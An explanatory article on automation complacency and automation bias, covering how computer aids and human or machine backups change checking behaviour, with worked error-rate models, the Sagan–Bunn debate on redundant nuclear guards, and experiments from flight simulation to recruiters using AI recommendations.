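# Automation complacency and the effect of backups on computer-assisted decisions

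## What computer aids, backups and complacency are

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the likelihood and seriousness of its errors warrant. Researchers first studied it in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, and later in hospitals, cars and other places where a computer advises or warns but a person makes the decision. People also behave differently when they know that a colleague or a second machine will check their work. Both effects matter to anyone who adds a check to a task, because the new check changes how the existing checkers behave.

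Suppose a radiologist reads X-ray images for a cancer screening programme, in which nearly everyone is healthy. On Monday she reads alone, so no one catches anything she misses. On Tuesday the hospital switches on software that marks any spot resembling a tumour. The software is an aid, meaning a computer system that advises, warns or marks items while a person makes the decision. On Wednesday the aid stays on and a colleague reads the same images after her. The colleague is a backup, meaning a person or machine that can catch or reverse an error made by the first decision-maker.

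When the radiologist uses the software on Tuesday, she can make two new kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when the software leaves a tumour unmarked and she passes an image in which she would have found it on her own. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation from the aid, as when she recalls a healthy patient because the software marked a harmless shadow. Nobody can tell from a single missed tumour that she made an omission error, since she might have missed it without the software too. Experiments therefore have to compare people working with and without an aid.

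Such an error may come from complacency, if she skimmed the unmarked images, or from automation bias, which means relying on a computer's output, or the lack of it, instead of weighing the evidence oneself. Automation bias can occur without complacency. For example, she might study a suspicious shadow for a full minute and still dismiss it because the software left it unmarked. In practice the two are hard to separate, and the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that they are overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

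On Wednesday, the radiologist may also relax because her colleague will look later, or the colleague may relax because a person and a computer have already looked. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. If the hospital later lets the software clear the plainly normal images by itself, and the software fails one morning, whoever then has to read all the images is a fallback, a backup that must take over the task when the first person or machine fails.

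### Four arrangements

The radiologist using her software is checking an aid. She makes the final decision, and she can check the image itself instead of trusting the software's mark.

A second person can check the same work. The two readers can work at the same time (a parallel double check) or one after the other (a sequential double check). The second reader may know what the first decided or may be blinded to it. If they disagree, the hospital needs some form of arbitration to settle the case.

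A machine can also review a person's decision, as when a ball-tracking system overturns a tennis umpire's call that a ball was out. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described machine checks on human error in industrial plants, ranging from simple hardware interlocks to complex computation during operation. She advised checking the effects of an operator's actions, except where the operator must follow a fixed sequence, because checking effects does not assume that there is only one way to reach the result. Knowing that a machine may correct a decision can change what the person decides.

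Finally, a person may have to take over from a machine, as a driver does when a self-steering car reaches a situation it cannot handle. This is harder than reviewing a finished decision, because the person has to make a new one, often within seconds, about a situation the machine has been managing.

All of these carry the risk that a person won't know which tasks the computer is dealing with or how. Bainbridge, drawing on 1977 work by Enstrom and Rouse, noted that people must know this to avoid the problems of a human team that has never settled who is responsible for what.

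### Counting errors when problems are rare

Most of the evidence on aids and double checks is based on counts of four outcomes: a real problem flagged, a real problem missed, a harmless case flagged and a harmless case passed. Sensitivity is the share of real problems flagged, and specificity is the share of harmless cases passed. The table gives invented but realistic counts for one reader and 1,000 images, of which 6 show a tumour. The left-hand column shows her results when she flags an image only on strong evidence, and the right-hand column shows them when she flags on weaker evidence.

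| 1,000 images, 6 with a tumour | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours flagged | 4 | 5 |
| Tumours missed | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless images flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless images passed | 974 | 934 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 83% |
| Specificity | 98% | 94% |
| Flags that are real | 4 of 24 | 5 of 65 |

Her decision threshold is how much evidence she requires before saying yes. It is distinct from how well she tells cases apart, and the table keeps that ability nearly constant. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for choices of this kind, supposes that every image gives the reader some quantity of evidence for a tumour. Harmless images cluster around a low average and tumours around a higher one. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, measures the ability to discriminate:

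d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The strict column gives 0.43 + 2.05 and the lenient column 0.97 + 1.55, so d′ is about 2.5 in both. The extra tumour in the lenient column came entirely from a lower threshold, which also led to the recall of 40 more healthy people. A study that reports only that an aid helped readers find more tumours has therefore not shown that they read better, because they may just have said yes more often.

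These numbers can mislead when prevalence is low, meaning that real problems are rare. A reader who passed all 1,000 images without opening them would be right 99.4% of the time. If 300 of the 1,000 images showed a tumour, the strict reader, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, would flag about 200 tumours and 14 harmless images, so more than nine flags in ten would be real. With six tumours, only one flag in six is real. An aid can therefore seem trustworthy on a test set with many tumours but raise mostly false alarms in daily screening. Having few tumours also makes the results less stable. With six, one more miss lowers sensitivity by 17 percentage points.

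Designers of warning systems face the same trade-off when they set the machine's own threshold. They tend to set it low because missing a real hazard looks worse than a needless alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on automated warnings, describes how frequent false alarms produce a "cry-wolf" effect, in which the operator starts to ignore the machine. The problem is worse when hazards are rare and the designer insists on few misses. The paper cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person and a warning system together may outperform the person alone only when the system's false alarm rate is fairly low.

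### From the cockpit to the control room

The word complacency entered this field through aviation. On 29 December 1972 an Eastern Airlines Lockheed L-1011 was circling near Miami at 2,000 feet while its crew dealt with a blown bulb in the landing gear display. Harris (2014) recounts in *Improving aircraft safety* that the whole crew was working on the fault and, despite an alarm, nobody noticed that the autopilot had disconnected and the aircraft was gently descending. It crashed into the Everglades. The circumstances fit a later experimental finding, reported in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

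An early definition came from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and controllers. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, described complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. This defines complacency as a state of mind, which investigators can rarely observe after a crash. In a 1993 monitoring experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues instead counted missed malfunctions.

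By then Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had shifted attention from the operator's attitude to the operator's job. Her paper, mostly about process plants such as chemical works, starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. The designer's own errors then become a major source of operating problems. The designer also leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and gives little thought to supporting them.

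Automation leaves the operator mainly to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either. Vigilance studies since 1950 had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators are bad at monitoring equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Stepping in requires skills that fade without practice.

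Her most serious objection is that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The computer decides faster, using more variables and more exact criteria, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor standard for assessing the computer's decisions. Bainbridge therefore called the monitor's task impossible.

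She suggested remedies, most of which had drawbacks. If a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when these are technically inferior. Artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust the system. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aiding, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Her final irony about training is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

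The paper argues from other people's findings and reports no new experiment. Its strongest claim fits a control system better than an aid. A radiologist can examine the X-ray and form her own opinion of it, but a plant operator facing a fast controller has no time to do the equivalent. The point about staying vigilant when very little happens applies to the radiologist more easily, since she may read hundreds of normal images in a row. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) later extended the argument to the whole discipline, which tends to treat human variability as a liability even though its training, procedures and automation would hardly work without it.

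In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms for relying on automation too much and too little. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms from systems whose designers ignored how rare the hazard was. They also defined abuse as automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. This role closely resembles Bainbridge's arbitrary collection of tasks. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

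*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of misuse and one of disuse. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automated controllers, which undermined the benefits. Making people warier of a machine to reduce misuse risks causing disuse instead.

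### Why the word is disputed

The word "complacency" still carries a moral overtone. Flight Safety Foundation (2010) defined the aviation form as over-relying on automation, trusting it excessively and failing to exercise vigilance, and quoted a description of pilots "abdicating responsibility" to it. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, cites Moray and Inagaki's objection from 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal when the fault may lie in poor system design.

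Others doubt that the word explains anything. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, reports the criticism that it belongs to "folk models", which replace one large term with another instead of breaking it into parts. The label is common in rail investigations too. Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents it examined back to 2005. In a near miss close to Doncaster in 2015, the team had walked back along the line once that day with trains running, without incident, and assumed they could do it again after lunch. All of them agreed that complacency was a factor, but their assumption explains more than the label does. It suggests a judgement about risk, which is how Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist, proposed in 2012 to describe such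 behaviour.

The term used to describe errors affects how an organisation responds to them. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that "over-reliance", a term closely related to complacency, suggests that the user is at fault. Managers therefore favour training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes of the errors.

There is also the possibility that checking less is sensible. Suppose the strict column of the table describes the software instead of the radiologist. It leaves 976 images unmarked, and 2 of them show a tumour. If a careful second look would catch half of such tumours, she must look carefully at 976 images to find one more. In general an extra look is worth making when

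p × c × L > k

where p is the chance that an unmarked case hides a problem, c the chance that a careful look finds it, L the loss if it stays hidden and k the cost of looking. With these numbers L has to exceed 976 times k. A missed cancer may well clear that bar, and a misspelt word in an office memo would not. Skimming is complacent in the first case and reasonable in the second, though the two people behave identically.

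Calling someone complacent requires a standard for how much checking would have been right, and few accident reports supply one. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to build such a standard for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, by working out the best pattern of attention and assigning a penalty to participants' strategies. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model gave higher penalties to the monitoring of participants who had worked with constant, highly reliable automation.

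## How much a second check adds, and when it adds nothing

Suppose the radiologist misses 10% of tumours, the colleague who reads after her also misses 10%, and either of them can recall a patient. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, together they miss only 1% of tumours (10% of 10%). The gain in percentage points is larger with weaker checkers. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of a checker who finds 70% of faulty components. A second such checker would raise the figure to 91%, and a third to 97.3%. Cymek cautions that people who repeat each other's work are rarely independent, which makes the real gain hard to predict.

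### When both checkers miss the same cases

For two checkers with the same miss rate p, the share of problems that both miss is

joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both people miss exactly the same cases. If p is 10% and ρ is 0.3, the joint miss rate is 1% + 2.7%, or 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% rate for independent errors. If ρ is 1, the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as for one person, so the second check adds nothing.

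Two checkers can miss the same cases without any contact, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose one tumour in ten lies in dense tissue, where each of two radiologists misses 55%, and each misses 5% of the rest. Each radiologist then misses 10% overall. Working separately, both miss about 30% of the tumours in dense tissue and 3.25% of all tumours.

Engineers ran into the same difficulty with machines. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea of building reliable systems from unreliable parts to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, which grew out of the difficulty of making a computer work with thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Engineers then learned to estimate the reliability of such systems by multiplying failure rates. Two components that each fail once in 10,000 should fail together once in 100 million if their failures are independent,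 a figure that no laboratory test could establish. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean after the aircraft flew into volcanic ash. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because it could not handle a number that was too large. Its identical backup shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason.

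A good second checker therefore needs to fail on different cases from the first. Suppose the hospital replaces the colleague with software that misses 20% of the easy tumours but only 5% of the hard ones. On its own, the software misses 18.5% of all tumours, nearly twice as many as the colleague. Yet if the radiologist gives every mark proper attention, she and the software together miss about 1.2%, compared with 3.25% for the two radiologists.

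Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the theory for breast screening. In their first model, the chance that reader and software both overlook a tumour is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other, and negative if each is good where the other is weak. This model assumes that the reader searches the image before looking at the marks, and then judges a marked spot just as she would judge one she had found herself. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers keep to this, so they built a second model that lets the software influence the reader in any way. For each class of cases,

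reader's miss rate = m + f × t

where m is her miss rate when the software marks the tumour, f is the software's own miss rate, and t is how much her miss rate rises when the software fails. They called t the importance index.

Their worked example uses invented figures of a realistic size. Nine cancers in ten are easy to detect. The software misses 7% of these, and the reader misses 14% when the software is right and 18% when it is wrong, so t is only 4 percentage points. The software misses 41% of the difficult cancers, and the reader's miss rate rises from 40% to 90% when it does. Overall, she misses 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on the easy cases lowers this only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. Even with perfect software she would miss 16.6%, because she also dismisses tumours that it has marked correctly.

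As Strigini and colleagues point out, the index t may be large only because a class mixes easier cases, on which reader and software both succeed, with harder ones, on which both fail. The software might then have no influence on the reader. The index may also change, since readers may pay less attention once they notice that the software has improved.

Trial data suggest that a second check can add little on the cases where readers need help. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without the leading mammography software of the time. The errors of readers and software were strongly correlated. The software tended to mark cancers that readers would have recalled anyway, and it missed most of the cancers that readers missed without it. This was an early product, and a newer one may miss different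 cancers, but its average sensitivity would not show whether it does.

### When both checkers relax

So far we have assumed that both people work as hard as they would alone. If each relaxes enough to miss 20%, and ρ is still 0.3, the joint miss rate is 4% + 4.8%, or 8.8%. The hospital is then paying two people to do only slightly better than one careful reader, who misses 10%.

The same formula gives the break-even point, the individual miss rate at which two checkers do only as well as one careful person who misses 10%. Two independent checkers who each miss a share r jointly miss r², so they break even when r is √0.10, or about 32%. Each checker's miss rate can therefore more than triple before the pair does worse than the careful person. Correlation lowers the break-even point, to 22% when ρ is 0.3.

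People who know that someone else is also checking might try harder instead of relaxing. The reasons Cymek lists include wanting to outdo a colleague or make up for a weak one. Laboratory results also differ. Cymek's teams found more targets than people working alone, but in an earlier study using a simulated chemical plant, pairs together did not check significantly more automated decisions than single operators did.

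A second checker adds false alarms even when both checkers are diligent. If either reader can recall a patient, a healthy woman is cleared only when both pass her image. Two independent readers, each with a specificity of 95%, clear 0.95², or 90.25%, of healthy women and recall the other 9.75%. Among 1,000 women of whom 6 have a tumour, the second reader raises the number of healthy women recalled from about 50 to 97. In the ideal case, where each reader independently misses 10% of tumours, the second reader finds on average about half a tumour more. That is roughly 87 extra recalls of healthy women for each extra tumour found.

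A hospital could instead recall a patient only if both readers flag her. False alarms then drop to 0.25%, but the pair misses 19% of tumours, almost twice as many as one reader. Arbitration avoids the choice between these two rules, but it adds a third judgement that can also be wrong.

### When checking is worth the trouble

People may also relax because, with a backup in place, checking no longer pays. The rule given earlier for when an extra look is worthwhile needs one more term to cover this. In fresh notation, a person who weighs only costs checks the aid's output when

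q·d·L·(1 − b) > c

where q is the chance that the aid is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if nobody does, b the share of errors that the backup catches, and c the cost of checking.

Suppose an office worker's software is wrong in 1% of cases. A check takes 3 minutes and finds 90% of the errors, and each missed error takes 500 minutes to fix. Without a backup, a check saves 0.01 × 0.9 × 500 = 4.5 minutes on average, so the worker checks, and 0.1% of cases end in error. If the firm adds a reviewer who catches half of all errors, the worker's check saves only 2.25 minutes, less than the 3 minutes it takes. The worker stops checking, and 0.5% of cases end in error, five times as many as before the firm added the reviewer.

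| Share of errors the backup catches | Does the worker check? | Cases ending in error | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | Yes | 0.10% | 3.5 minutes |
| 30% | Yes | 0.07% | 3.35 minutes |
| 40% | No | 0.60% | 3 minutes |
| 50% | No | 0.50% | 2.5 minutes |
| 90% | No | 0.10% | 0.5 minutes |

The costs in the table cover the worker's time and the rework, but not the backup. Uncaught errors jump once the backup catches more than a third of all errors, because the worker then stops checking. They return to their original level only when the backup catches 90%, the share the worker used to find.

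Total time can still fall. With the backup that catches half, the worker saves 3 minutes per case, while expected rework rises from 0.5 to 2.5 minutes. If the backup takes less than a minute per case, the firm saves time overall. The worker is not being complacent, because complacency means checking less than the likelihood and severity of errors warrant.

This verdict depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a customer also loses 4,500 minutes to each error, which the worker ignores. The worker still stops checking once the firm adds the backup, but the full loss per error is now 5,000 minutes. Before the backup, the average time spent or lost per case was 8 minutes, made up of 3 minutes of checking and 5 minutes of expected loss. With the backup, it is 25 minutes, nearly all of it the customer's. If the worker had kept checking alongside the backup, it would have been 5.5 minutes.

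The model assumes that people know how often the aid fails and how much the backup catches, which they rarely do. It also assumes that the backup is as good at catching errors a careful worker would miss as it is at catching other errors. Still, it offers a reason why people might put in less effort when they have a backup, even if they are neither lazy nor inattentive.

### Sagan's argument about nuclear guards

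After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American authorities rushed to add guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. One reason was common failure, where an added component can bring down all the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, which quotes the article at length, includes his example from aircraft design. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, would also destroy the remaining engines. If each engine fails on 1% of flights (an invented figure) and the aircraft can fly on one engine, it is lost on 1% of flights with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any new recruit might be an insider who helps the attackers.

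Sagan's second mechanism was shirking. Unlike mechanical components, guards know that they have a backup and may leave the work to each other. The third was overcompensation, or taking greater risks because a safeguard exists. A backup that catches half of all errors brings no gain if people respond by working faster and making twice as many errors.

Sagan's main case of overcompensation was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, NASA's contractor, had worried that cold would stiffen a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in the booster rocket. Four senior managers at the firm first supported a delay but, according to Sagan, changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that a second ring sat behind the first. The cold impaired both rings, so the case also involves a common failure. Its interpretation is disputed. The official inquiry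 stressed pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan stressed procedures under which risky operations had come to count as acceptable.

The most detailed reply to the shirking argument, Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), concerned its numbers. Bunn describes Sagan's model as one in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that with six guards nobody does anything. In Bunn's version, each extra guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job, assuming the guards otherwise act independently.

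| Guards | Each loses 15 points (Sagan) | Each loses 15% of current value (Bunn) | Each loses 5% of current value (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The collapse comes from subtracting rather than multiplying, and Bunn found no public data on how strong shirking is. He argued for multiplication because many sites employ large guard forces, so experienced managers evidently do not expect a collapse. This is better evidence of what managers believe than of how guards behave. Bunn also argued that numbers might make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. It would also allow a rule that two people must always be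 present at critical points, which would hinder an insider. Bunn acknowledged that Sagan had issued a warning and had not advised against more guards.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that the pitfalls had been overstated, and separated two kinds of related failure that call for different mathematics. In a cascade, one component damages another, as in Sagan's engine fire. In the other kind, an outside cause affects several components at once, as the volcanic ash did. George Apostolakis raised the more basic doubt that a second guard may not be redundant at all, because one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. This applies less to radiologists, because a second reader can do the whole job.

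*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests the three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Infiltration by insiders made security rise and then fall as the site hired more guards. Neither shirking nor overcompensation made the system backfire on its own. Shirking alone only wasted effort, but it worsened the infiltration problem because the site then hired still more people. The result for shirking depends heavily on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, whereas Sagan's model let it reach zero. The more useful finding is that the backfiring disappeared when the site expanded its capacity to supervise guards along with their number.

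None of this establishes how real guards behave. Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged with laser weapons. However, guards know when such a test is under way and are probably least inclined to shirk then. At a 2017 event recorded in *Insider Threats*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Sagan called the exchange with Bunn "more theoretical" and said it had made both of them realise how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

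## Why people check a reliable system less

The rule for when checking is worthwhile assumes that a person weighs the effort of checking against the loss it might prevent. People who watch a machine for an hour rarely make that comparison, but they still tend to check less when the machine is reliable, as they would if they followed the rule.

Suppose a pilot in a flight simulator keeps the aircraft on course by hand and moves fuel between tanks, while software monitors the engine gauges and corrects any reading that drifts out of range. At first the pilot checks the gauges every few seconds. Each check takes her eyes off the course, where she would see an error at once, and the gauges are almost always normal, so she starts to check them less often. Nothing bad happens because the software is correcting the faults, and she comes to trust it more. When the software misses a fault, she doesn't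 notice until she next checks the gauges, or ever if the reading has returned to normal by then.

Checking less often can also lead a pilot to overestimate how reliable the software is. Suppose it corrects 90 of every 100 faults and misses the other 10, which she can notice only by checking. If she sees all 10, she knows that it catches 90%. If she checks so rarely that she sees only 2, she will think it catches about 98%, which gives her a reason to check even less. A 2012 paper by Innes-Jones, quoted by Aerossurance, described operators as weighing a lower workload against the perceived risk that the automation will fail. In this example, checking less lowers the perceived risk without changing the actual risk.

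### The 1993 flight simulation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a task much like a pilot's. In four 30-minute sessions on a personal computer, the participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems. The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected, and the participants had to catch the rest. Reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

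After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than participants using one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was or whether its reliability changed.

The single-task result shows that the failures were easy enough to see, so the participants who missed them had their attention elsewhere. It also suggests that boredom was not the main cause, since participants who only had to watch should have been the most bored. Boredom may matter more in a real control room, where shifts last for hours and faults are much rarer.

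The experiment found a difference between constant and changing reliability, although people often cite it as proof that high reliability breeds complacency. The constant group included participants whose automation was poor from start to finish. If people matched their watchfulness to the quality of the machine, those participants should have been very watchful. People seem to settle into a routine with a machine that behaves the same way for long enough, even when it isn't very good. The effect took time to appear, so a 10-minute trial would probably have missed it, which matters for anyone testing a new system.

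### Experts, practice and workload

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes such results to where people direct their attention. The person, the situation and the automation all affect how much attention the automated task gets, and they influence one another over time. The same shift of attention can produce omission and commission errors. A pilot who has stopped attending to the gauges will miss a fault that the software does not report, and may act on a false report because she does not notice that the gauges contradict it.

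The review found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice usually means more hours with a machine that works, and during those hours people learn that they don't need to check it. A later section covers practice in which the machine sometimes fails. Aerossurance quotes a 1981 paper by Wiener that includes experience, training and knowledge among the causes of complacency, although they are supposed to prevent accidents. The finding about experts does not establish whether they are more or less complacent than novices.

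The attentional account and the checking rule imply different remedies. If people check less to save effort, paying them for accuracy should make them check more. If their attention drifts unintentionally, payment may do little, as may a warning to be careful. The review favours the attentional account, at least for automation bias, which it says training and instructions cannot prevent. But people lose nothing by ignoring an instruction, so the failure of instructions does not show whether a large enough reward would make people check more.

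### How often should a person look?

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. For example, if a pilot's other work lets her check a gauge only once every 30 seconds, she will catch about a third of the faults that show on it for only 10 seconds, however conscientious she is. On Moray's argument, she is complacent only if she looks less often than an optimal sampler, someone who divides their looks among the tasks in the best possible way.

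For a fault that persists until somebody notices it, a simple model gives the best interval between looks. Let k be the cost of a look, λ the number of failures per minute, and D the cost of each minute that a failure goes unnoticed. A person who looks every T minutes spends k/T per minute on looking. Each failure waits T/2 minutes on average, which costs λDT/2 per minute. The total is lowest when

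T = √(2k / λD)

Suppose the automation fails once an hour, and a minute of unnoticed failure is as bad as having to check 30 times. The best interval between checks is then 2 minutes. If an improved version fails once in 100 hours, the best interval becomes 20 minutes, and the average delay before the person notices a failure grows from 1 minute to 10. An investigator who saw only the longer delay might call this person complacent, even though she is checking at the best interval under the model.

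According to SKYbrary, the optimal rate of checking is very hard to define rigorously for someone supervising a system. The formula above requires values for the effort of each look and the harm from each minute of delay. Another standard, from signal theory, depends only on how fast the instrument moves. It requires two looks per cycle of the fastest movement, so a needle that can swing up and back in 10 seconds needs a look every 5 seconds. That rule ignores both the effort of looking and any software monitoring the same needle.

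*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, the flight-simulation model described earlier, shows how much a judgement of complacency depends on the standard used. The model penalised participants with constant, highly reliable automation more heavily, but they monitored more efficiently over time, when growing complacency should have made them worse. The paper therefore rejects complacency as the explanation for their poor monitoring overall. Unlike that model, the formula above allows longer gaps between looks at a more reliable machine, so a participant who looked less often as the machine improved could meet the formula's standard but fail the model's.

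Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from missed failures, so Moray's objection weakens their 1993 experiment as evidence of it. The objection does not change their finding that people missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant, and those misses can still do harm. If even a person who checks the displays as well as possible misses dangerous faults, the job gives one person too much to watch.

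### Looking without noticing

A later study, *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), tracked the eyes of 96 participants as they monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The participants spread their attention fairly evenly across the displays, whereas they should have looked at the 95% display least if people watch reliable machines less. Their success at detecting failures also hardly varied with reliability. They detected failures less well when the workload was high, as the attentional account predicts.

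A difference in reliability between neighbouring displays doesn't seem to shift people's attention consistently, which fits poorly with the simple account that people look at a system less as they come to trust it. The participants may have had too little time to learn which display was best, or may have found it easier to scan all of them than to keep track.

The kind of failure mattered much more. Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm directs the person to something they can check and find harmless, whereas a miss leaves them to find the problem unprompted. An aid that rarely gives false alarms may therefore still be hard to supervise if its remaining errors are all misses.

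People can also look at the evidence and fail to take it in. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments in which an aid diagnosed faults in a simulated control task. Some participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not called up all the readings they needed to check it, which is the withdrawal of attention that the 2010 review describes. Others had called up the readings that contradicted the aid. Some of these participants apparently discounted what they saw, while others seem to have processed it so inattentively that they did not notice the contradiction.

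Such a person would pass Moray's test, because she looked as often as she should have. Counting looks can therefore understate the problem. Similarly, a rule requiring people to open a file or click through the source data guarantees only that the data were on the screen. It is harder to establish whether someone discounted the data or didn't notice them, because that requires inferring what went on in the person's mind after the look. One possible explanation for not noticing is mind wandering. Aerossurance quotes researchers at two French institutes, ONERA and CNRS, who think mind wandering may be closely related to the trouble people have in following what an automated system is doing, but who say that nobody has yet demonstrated a causal link.

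A separate problem arises when a machine that used to work well gets worse without warning. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment that Tan and colleagues published in 2026. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially right 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5% or 10%, and participants could report that it was failing. The reanalysis estimated how far reliability had to fall for half the participants to have reported a failure after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 screens. Participants made more reports when the drop was larger and when they monitored the aid for longer. When the drop was small, they reported failure less often if the aid had started at 90% rather than 75%.

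A person who counted errors would find a small decline easier to detect in the better aid. Over 100 screens, a fall from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors from 10 to 15, and that number normally varies by about 3 between batches of 100. A fall from 75% to 70% raises it from 25 to 30, but the normal variation is more than 4, so the five extra errors are harder to notice. People nevertheless reported less with the better aid, which suggests they were reluctant to believe that a good machine had become less reliable. However, the low end of the scale includes the condition with no loss, in which any report of failure is wrong. The difference may partly reflect fewer false reports from people with the 90% aid, whose reports also rose more steeply as the loss grew.

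### Recruiters with better and worse software

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether the quality of an aid changes how hard professionals work. He hired 181 recruiters through an online freelance platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and asked each to assess 44 applications for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers.

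He randomly assigned the recruiters to receive either no AI recommendations or recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. He told them how accurate their AI was. They assessed 4 applications without the AI and 8 with it, and learned after each whether they had been right. They then assessed 32 more without feedback. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main analysis covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

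On average, recruiters with any of the three AIs were more accurate than those without one, and recruiters with the perfect AI were the most accurate. But recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI, spent more time on each application, and opened more of its sections. The group with the 85% AI was less attentive despite the bonus, which was worth up to half an hour's pay for the average recruiter.

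The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a 10-point scale that combined whether a decision was right with how confident the recruiter was in it. On a plain count of right and wrong decisions, the difference was in the same direction but weaker and less precise, so some of the advantage may have come from confidence that better matched whether the decision was right. According to the abstract, recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, but Dell’Acqua found minimal differences in accuracy between the first and second halves of the 32 applications. Any learning must have happened mostly during the practice phase.

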